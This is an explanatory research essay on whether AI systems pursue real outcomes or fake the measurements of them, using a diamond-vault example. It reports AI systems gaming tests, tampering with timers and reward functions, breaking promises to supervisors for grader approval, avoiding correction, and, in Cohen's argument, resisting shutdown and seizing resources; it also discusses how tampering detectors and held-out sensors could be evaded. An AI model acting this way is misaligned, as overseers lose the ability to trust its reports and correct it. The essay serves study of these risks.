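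The added passage is unrealistic because plans don't usually include a statement of whether they will leave evidence. But an advanced system might well work out what an overseer would notice, especially if it were trying to avoid detection. None of these experiments included such a system. Roger and colleagues generated the examples in advance, and none were selected for their ability to evade the detectors.

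Daniels and colleagues' result suggests that the contradictory readings may not be essential. They applied ACE, which trains two heads to agree on the labelled data and disagree on some of the rest, and gave it no measurements for the untrusted examples. On the code vault, it came within 0.01 of the evidence probe's AUROC. On the stories, it did much better than the baselines but not as well as the evidence probe. It could therefore be useful against a system that never leaves a failed attempt behind. But ACE needs an assumption about how often the two concepts disagree. Daniels and colleagues set this to 10%, which was also roughly the share of fake positives in the untrusted data, and someone guarding a real vault wouldn't know that share.

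In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tried a related approach on models trained to behave differently in different contexts. Their detectors learned what a model's activations normally look like and flagged departures. They separated normal from abnormal behaviour well on some tasks, but no detector worked for every model and task. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses but not yet for high-stakes ones.

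### Where good measurements exist

These detection methods assume that we have several measurements that would be reliable if nobody tampered with them. Roger and colleagues think this is true of many practical tasks. For example, a power plant operator could compare meters at many points to catch a system that was secretly buying electricity elsewhere. A reviewer of the benchmark objected that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks we would want advanced AI to do.

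The objection is strongest for work whose value appears late or is hard for people to judge. Roger and colleagues give the example of AI safety research, where people may recognise a good solution once it is complete but be very bad at judging the steps towards it. If a system produced worthless research that looked good, there might be no tampering to detect. The objection seems much weaker for diamonds, tumours and electricity.

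Tampering by other people is a problem even when the measurements are good. If a thief tries to fake the cameras and the vault's AI system stops the thief, the recording may contain the same signs of an attempt as a successful theft, although the diamond is safe and the final readings are true. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't tell these cases apart. If the owner penalised the system whenever the detector fired, the system would learn not to defend the cameras.

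### Sensors that the planner isn't scored on

Another proposal is to keep some sensors out of the score. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* considers a planner that chooses the actions *a* with the highest expected value of

*u*(*S*),

where *S* is what the scored sensors will show and *u* is how good that looks. The *held-out* sensors, *H*, don't appear in this expression. A plan that fools only *S* therefore gets the same score as one that fools both, and if fooling *H* takes any effort that could go into fooling *S* more reliably, the planner will leave *H* alone. The predictor, which has learned to predict both, would then show a diamond on the scored camera and an empty pedestal on the held-out one.

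This is a good argument, but a plan can fool a held-out sensor by accident. A screen hung some distance from two neighbouring cameras would fool both. In the comments on the proposal, one reader pointed out that extra scored cameras could make this worse. If only one camera is scored, it is easiest to interfere with that camera, but if a whole grid is scored, it may be easier to make a counterfeit diamond, which would fool the held-out cameras too. It would be better to hold out a different kind of sensor, such as a scale under the pedestal if all the scored sensors are cameras.

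The check also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If the owner finds a mismatch and keeps redesigning the system until the mismatch disappears, the final system may be one that fools every sensor. The person who proposed the check agreed that this makes it good for about one use. Another commenter replied that the check could provide progressively weaker evidence over several rounds, particularly if each round began with a very different design.

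A thief, unlike the planner, has a reason to fool everyone. Comparing the thief's picture of the diamond with earlier recordings will reveal the switch if the picture lacks a tiny flaw visible in the recordings, but not if the thief has studied the diamond well enough to copy it perfectly. The proposed actions may still contain evidence of the theft, but the predictor may never have computed whether the diamond was stolen, because it would predict the same readings either way.

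In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) raises a different objection to using held-out sensors to train a reporter. The owner would show people the extra readings to make their labels more accurate, but a human simulator could predict those readings too and give the answer that a person who saw all of them would give. This need not take much more computation, and the model might notice the hidden sensors or infer their locations from the owner's past behaviour. Extra sensors therefore make the simulated person better informed but don't turn the simulator into a direct translator.

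Asking the model what an imaginary sensor would show is not enough either. All of its training examples come from installed sensors. If the model detects that a described sensor doesn't exist, it might reasonably predict what the data file would contain if someone had entered a false description. And if the system would have found and faked the readings of any sensor in the room, the faked reading is arguably the correct answer.

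### Different reasons for the same picture

ARC's more ambitious idea is to look at why the model predicts a picture of a diamond, rather than look for particular signs of tampering. On ordinary nights, the picture stays the same from frame to frame because light keeps bouncing off the same stable object. If a thief swaps the diamond for a copy between two frames, the picture again stays the same, but now because the thief designed the copy to look like the original. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding an explanation for the model's predictions on trusted nights, then checking whether the same explanation applies on each new night.

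One of the essay's test cases uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A small pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. Two sensors each report the state of one cell. In training, the second sensor always fires 200 steps after the first because the same glider passes over both. Later, two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart. The readings are the same as in training, but a model that predicted them by tracking the gliders would have computed them differently.

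When ARC published this proposal, it had no adequate definition of an "explanation" and no method for finding one in a large network. It is also unclear how different a reason has to be before it counts as abnormal. If the guards install a new kind of lock and it stops a robbery, the diamond stays on camera partly for a reason that never occurred in training. A strict detector would raise a false alarm in this case, but making it more lenient might cause it to miss a new kind of faked footage.

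Even full access to a model may not always be enough to tell two mechanisms apart. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explores this problem with a test for prime numbers. To test a number *n*, the Fermat test picks a random smaller number *a* and checks whether dividing *aⁿ* by *n* leaves a remainder of *a*. Every prime passes, and nearly every other number fails for most choices of *a*. But rare exceptions, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*.

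The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes the test because no prime factor repeats and subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. A prime passes for a much simpler reason, but the test gives the same result. In the analogy, being prime corresponds to the diamond, passing the test to the picture of a diamond, and a Carmichael number to a successful fake. Someone who searched for a number that passed the test and had some property rare among primes might well find a Carmichael number.

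Stronger tests can catch numbers like 561. Dividing 2<sup>140</sup> by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing 67<sup>2</sup>, or 4,489, by 561 leaves a remainder of 1. If *n* is prime, 1 and *n* − 1 are the only positive numbers below *n* whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*, so 561 can't be prime. This check uses steps from the same kind of calculation as the Fermat test, but someone using the Fermat test would have no reason to look at them. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test for a long time before they found efficient stronger ones in the 1970s. A training algorithm might likewise find a good predictor of sensor readings without finding anything that separates real diamonds from fakes.

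ARC gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of the claim "different mechanisms can always be distinguished efficiently" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If it is false, other approaches are affected too. No loss function could train a direct translator if no efficient translation procedure existed, and studying the network's activations wouldn't reveal a distinction the network never computes. We might then hesitate to say that the model knows about the tampering at all.

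That estimate concerns a guarantee for every possible case, so it shouldn't make us pessimistic about ordinary ones. ARC had not found a clear example of two mechanisms that nobody can efficiently tell apart, and even prime numbers did not qualify. A theft from a vault also leaves many more traces than a prime number does, including footprints, power use and the thief's purchases.

If the mechanisms can't be distinguished, the owner could still make the sensors so hard to fool that protecting the diamond is easier than fooling them. ARC is uneasy about relying on this, because the strength of the sensors might be the only thing stopping the most capable systems from tampering. A more modest goal is to make tampering too difficult to happen by accident. A system would then have to search deliberately for a way to tamper. To do that, the part that proposes actions might need to represent the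 difference between tampering and guarding the diamond, even if the part that predicts the video does not.

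## Whether a trained system would pursue the object or the reading

A system may represent the difference between a safe diamond and a faked picture of one and still choose actions only for what the camera will show. To find out what it pursues, we have to see which outcome its actions still produce when circumstances change.

The question comes up most directly in *reinforcement learning*. An *agent*, any system that acts, receives a number called a *reward* after its actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it gets higher rewards. The vault's owner might write software that gives a reward of 1 for each night on which the camera shows a diamond, and 0 otherwise.

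*Reward tampering* means inappropriately influencing the process that produces the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish two kinds in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can change the reward function, the program that turns information into reward, or change the information that goes into it. Rewriting the vault's software so that it always outputs a reward of 1 is the first kind, and hanging a photograph in front of the lens is the second.

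### Two models of where reward comes from

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with its reward. Cohen and Hutter give a short version of the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation. In it, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward.

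The agent can explain its past rewards with two models. In the *distal model*, the reward equals the number on the box, while in the *proximal model* it equals the number the camera records. Both models fit the past equally well because the two numbers have always matched. The agent could test them by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The reward would then match the number on the paper, which would refute the distal model, and from then on the agent would plan to control what the camera records.

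The correlation is again complete, but here there is no jeweller to settle the question. The agent's reward always comes through the camera, so any experiment it runs will point to the camera as the source of its reward, and learning more about that source makes the problem worse.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen goes through the argument's six assumptions and discusses how several could fail.

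| The argument assumes that the agent | This could fail if |
|---|---|
| thinks of possible sources of reward at least as well as a person | the task is narrow enough for fixed habits |
| plans rationally and sees the value of finding out | its designers make it avoid untried plans |
| doesn't start out almost certain of the distal model | the proximal model is far more complicated |
| can test the models cheaply | it plans for only the next few rewards |
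| has some way to gain lasting control of its reward | it works in a sealed room |
| can defeat people who try to stop it | it isn't much more capable than they are |

An invented calculation shows how the second, third and fourth assumptions work together. Suppose that honest guarding earns an average of 0.95 a night, because the picture is occasionally empty. Covering the lens with a photograph would earn 1 a night if the proximal model is right and 0 if the distal model is right. The agent gives the proximal model a probability of *q* and has *T* nights left. It can guard throughout, or cover the lens for one night and then continue with whichever plan works. The expected gain from the test is

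0.05*qT* − 0.95(1 − *q*),

which is positive when *T* is greater than 19(1 − *q*)/*q*. If *q* is 50%, the test is worthwhile with more than 19 nights left. If *q* is 1%, it takes 1,881 nights, or about five years. If *q* is one in a billion, it takes about 19 billion nights.

Cohen thinks *q* would be tiny for an agent that plays chess, because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a story about a planet where a computer simulates a chess game. But an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers needs little extra to represent the proximal model. The vault system is such an agent, since it operates the locks and predicts the video.

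The owner could try to lower *q* by staging a few tampered nights and pressing a button to say that those rewards don't count. The agent could then adopt the model "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which still fits all the rewards it has seen. Cohen thinks that such exceptions might eventually make the proximal model too complicated to consider, and would like researchers to study whether they would.

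The calculation leaves out the owner, who might find the photograph the next morning and switch the system off. The agent would then receive a total reward of at most 1 from the test, so the test would be a bad plan for any agent with more than one night left. This is why the argument needs its last two assumptions. Cohen accepts that an agent that couldn't avoid being shut down would have little reason to tamper visibly. But the agent might learn the same thing without doing anything. If the diamond were out for cleaning on a night when the camera froze on an old frame, and the reward still arrived, that would refute the distal model.

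If all six assumptions hold, the agent would compete with people for all available energy, because it could always use more to make its camera slightly safer from asteroids or people. Cohen's proposed remedies each break an assumption. One is to build a pessimistic agent, which judges every plan by the worst result that any plausible model predicts. For a plan that nobody has tried, some model will predict disaster. Another is to seal the agent in a room with its operator and have it plan only for rewards that arrive before the door opens.

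### Removing the reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues look for designs in which tampering wouldn't benefit the agent, however capable it was. They use a grid where an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. Stepping on a certain square adds a fake diamond to the view, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and going to the goal area.

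One remedy for tampering with the reward function is to have the agent evaluate future states with its current reward function. Suppose *S*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t* and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time. An ordinary agent at time *k* maximises the sum of R(*S*ₜ; Θₜ) over future times, while the modified agent maximises the sum of R(*S*ₜ; Θₖ). The modified agent gains nothing by rewriting the function, because it still evaluates the results with the old one.

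But such an agent may also resist corrections. In another version of the grid, the initial reward function rewards rocks by mistake, and the user will correct it if the agent passes by. An agent that accounts for how the correction would change its later actions avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if its current reward function would always guide it has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds. This result holds only if the reward function has no direct effect on the world. That might be false if, for example, other people can read the function and respond to it.

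The remedy for input tampering most relevant to the vault is to base the reward on the agent's belief state instead of the latest picture. If the agent hangs a photograph over the lens, the photograph doesn't raise its estimated probability that the diamond is there, because it has a record of hanging it. This reward tracks the diamond itself as closely as any function of the agent's information can.

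But the reward function has to interpret the belief state correctly, which is the problem of building a direct translator. If the function extracts what a person watching the video would conclude, the system again has an incentive to fake the video. The encoding can also change with further training. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a model stores 90% confidence in one state as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model stores it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that didn't change to match the new encoding would then reward the opposite of what the designers intended.

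They also note that tampering is less attractive when the agent sees through the same camera that determines its reward, since covering the lens would also blind the agent. Using a separate camera just for scoring would remove this deterrent.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

These designs deal with agents that try to maximise reward, but researchers disagree about whether training produces such agents. Yudkowsky (2022) claims that no one knows how to use losses, sensory inputs or rewards to make a system's goals concern particular things in its environment, "rather than relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward". A goal might come to concern the environment by accident, as some human goals do. Yudkowsky adds that no known function of a webcam's input guarantees that the people outside its view are safe whenever the webcam shows the right things.

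The point about the webcam is hard to dispute, because a perfect fake would produce the same picture as a real diamond. The claim about training doesn't follow from it, because a network could choose its actions based on an internal state that tracks the diamond instead of on the current picture.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replies to Yudkowsky on the blog TurnTrout that reward shapes how a system thinks and needn't become its goal. He also argues that we have no better idea how to make an agent care about its sense data than how to make it care about diamonds, so we have no reason to treat sense data as the default goal.

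*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay on TurnTrout, gives the fuller argument. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. The robot later learns that the button causes the reward. It would press the button for that reason only if its decisions already depended on getting reward, but training has strengthened decisions about rubbish instead. Pressing the button would also train the robot to press buttons and leave the rubbish, which would work against its present goals. Turner thinks people avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason.

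Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner replies that it selects equally for whatever correlates with reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. This is a strong point, and it agrees with the evidence on shortcuts, where correlations and ease of learning determined which cue a network used.

Cohen responds to this in the Hear This Idea interview. An agent that has to succeed at a series of unfamiliar video games must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing, and it could then interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubts that a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to. These replies apply better to agents that have to discover new goals as they go than to a system that does one job the way it was trained to.

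The training method matters too. Turner's essay is mainly about methods that strengthen or weaken actions directly, and suggests the key factor is probably how much a system searches through options while it runs. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a reader's question about the essay, mentions that the writer Gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

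Whether the vault system would pursue the object or the reading depends on its design. Yudkowsky is right about Christiano and colleagues' version, because its search procedure explicitly selects actions based on the video it predicts they will produce. Turner's reply doesn't rebut him here, because the search's goal is written in the code and doesn't have to be trained in.

Now suppose the owner instead trains a network that turns camera frames directly into actions. After each night, a standard algorithm changes the weights in proportion to

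(*R* − *b*) ∇ log π(*a*),

where *R* is the night's reward, *b* is the average reward, π(*a*) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π(*a*) is the change in the weights that makes this action more likely. If the network has never covered the lens, no reward for covering the lens has ever entered the formula. Turner's account seems right for this case, although a habit learned elsewhere might still lead the network to tamper.

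If the network covers the lens by chance, the effect on its training depends on whether the owner notices. With *b* at 0.95, an unnoticed photograph gets a reward of 1, so *R* − *b* is 0.05 and the network becomes slightly more likely to do it again. If the owner notices and sets the reward to 0, *R* − *b* is −0.95, which has the opposite effect and is nineteen times as strong. The two effects balance if the owner catches 5% of the attempts, so catching more than that would discourage tampering on average. But the network might learn to tamper only when an inspection is unlikely.

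### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on what trained agents pursue uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10, and nothing else earned any. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

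The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but competently pursues something other than the reward it trained on. The definition excludes agents that simply fail. Let τ be the sequence of situations and actions that the agent produces. Its reward has to be low, and τ has to be more probable for an agent with some goal than for a mechanism with none:

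*p*(τ | agent) > *p*(τ | mechanism).

An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway, which makes it easy to overestimate how well an agent is doing. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, and suggests that the difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Varying the coin's position during training helped a great deal. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents were much more likely to pursue the coin when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. Varying the position was less effective in a maze game where the cheese was placed within a region around the top right corner. Agents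 kept heading for the corner unless that region was quite large.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agents routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

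These agents pursued the end of the level, which was neither the intended object nor the reading. It is part of the game world, as the coin is, so going there is like classifying waterbirds by the water. Similarly, a vault system might keep guarding the pedestal after the owner had moved the diamond to a safe. The results support Turner's claim that an agent can train on a reward without making it the goal, and Yudkowsky's more general point that a correct reward doesn't ensure the intended goal. They don't show whether an agent would tamper with the score if it could, because these games offered no way to change the score without playing.

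### Passing the test without doing the task

Language models provide evidence about systems that do have such opportunities. Developers often train them on programming tasks and reward them when the program passes a set of tests. Some models produce programs that pass the tests but don't do what the user asked for.

In a later essay on TurnTrout, Turner argues that people confuse two things when they call this "reward hacking". *Specification gaming* means producing high-scoring output in an unintended way, such as writing a program that works only on the tests. *Reward optimisation* means trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. Turner says specification gaming happens often in leading models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, cut corners more than any other released model Turner had used. For reward optimisation, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*,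 an Anthropic experiment in which researchers gradually led a model towards changing its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

The low figure is good evidence that this model had no strong tendency to rewrite its reward. As Turner acknowledges, it is weaker evidence about other ways of pursuing reward, because a model can also choose ordinary actions for the sake of their reward. The distinction can also be hard to apply. A reader's comment on *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* describes a model that had to make a program run faster and interfered with the timer instead. This is tampering with a measurement, like covering the lens, but the model may have been trying to satisfy a request for a low recorded time, with no concern for reward.

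Turner now thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that an agent wouldn't think about reward early in training, so there would be no such thoughts for reward to strengthen. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about clever AI systems that seek it, before their reinforcement learning begins.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence so far in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They start from the premise that a model that pursues the intended objective and one that pursues the grader's approval behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They therefore trained models on invented documents that changed the models' beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that what it rewarded seemed to conflict with what users or developers wanted.

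In one test, a model had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to complete a task. The model was a late version of OpenAI's o3, from 2025, taken from training that focused on its capabilities. It broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards completed tasks, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty. It often made the choice explicit in its written reasoning. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking as training goes on.

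A fixed habit of finishing tasks can't explain such a large difference, because the choice was the same both times. It is harder to rule out that the model took the grader's preferences as a sign of what its developers really wanted. Still, the difference is considerably stronger evidence of pursuing a proximal cause than a program that works only on its tests. The proximal cause here is the grader's judgement, which is part of the labelling process, rather than the stored number that Turner's argument was about.

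Turner has said what result would count against the claim that ordinary training doesn't produce reward optimisers. After standard training, a system would have to choose reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward more than 70% of the time, across a wide range of tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal itself. The 87% is above 70%, but it comes from a single situation in which breaking the promise did complete the task.

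### An experiment that would tell

A model that passes tests without doing the task may have misread the task, may have picked up a habit, or may be pursuing a good grade. If the instructions were only to "make the tests pass", a misreading may be enough to explain the behavior. A habit could form if a trick often worked in training, and the model might then use the trick regardless of its results. The model's written reasoning doesn't settle which explanation is right. Turner points out that a model may write about "getting reward" as a loose way of saying "doing well", or because it has read that AI systems think this way.

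Researchers could separate the explanations by starting with tasks where a model often games the tests, then making one change at a time.

| Change | Misread task | Habit | Pursuit of the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say plainly that only a working program counts | stops | continues | continues |
| Teach the model that the grader ignores the tests and checks the program | continues | continues | stops |
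| Use an unfamiliar kind of test that the old trick can't fool but a new one can | continues | stops | continues |

The first change would have to leave the model's beliefs about the grader alone, or a model that pursues the grade might stop gaming too. The second would use Højmark and colleagues' method. If a model continued gaming in all three cases, it might be pursuing the test results themselves, which come before the grade in the chain. Real models probably have a mixture of these tendencies, so the changes would likely affect how often the gaming occurs rather than stop it completely.

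The vault's owner could simulate a fire about to reach the pedestal. The system has time for one action. It can carry the diamond to a safe outside the camera's view, which leaves an empty picture and earns no reward, or it can hang a photograph in front of the lens, which earns full reward while the diamond burns. It can also stay and guard the pedestal, as an agent with a goal like the CoinRun agent's might. The owner would first have to check that the system can predict how each action would affect the diamond and the picture. Otherwise, the system might leave the diamond in place only because it didn't understand the fire.
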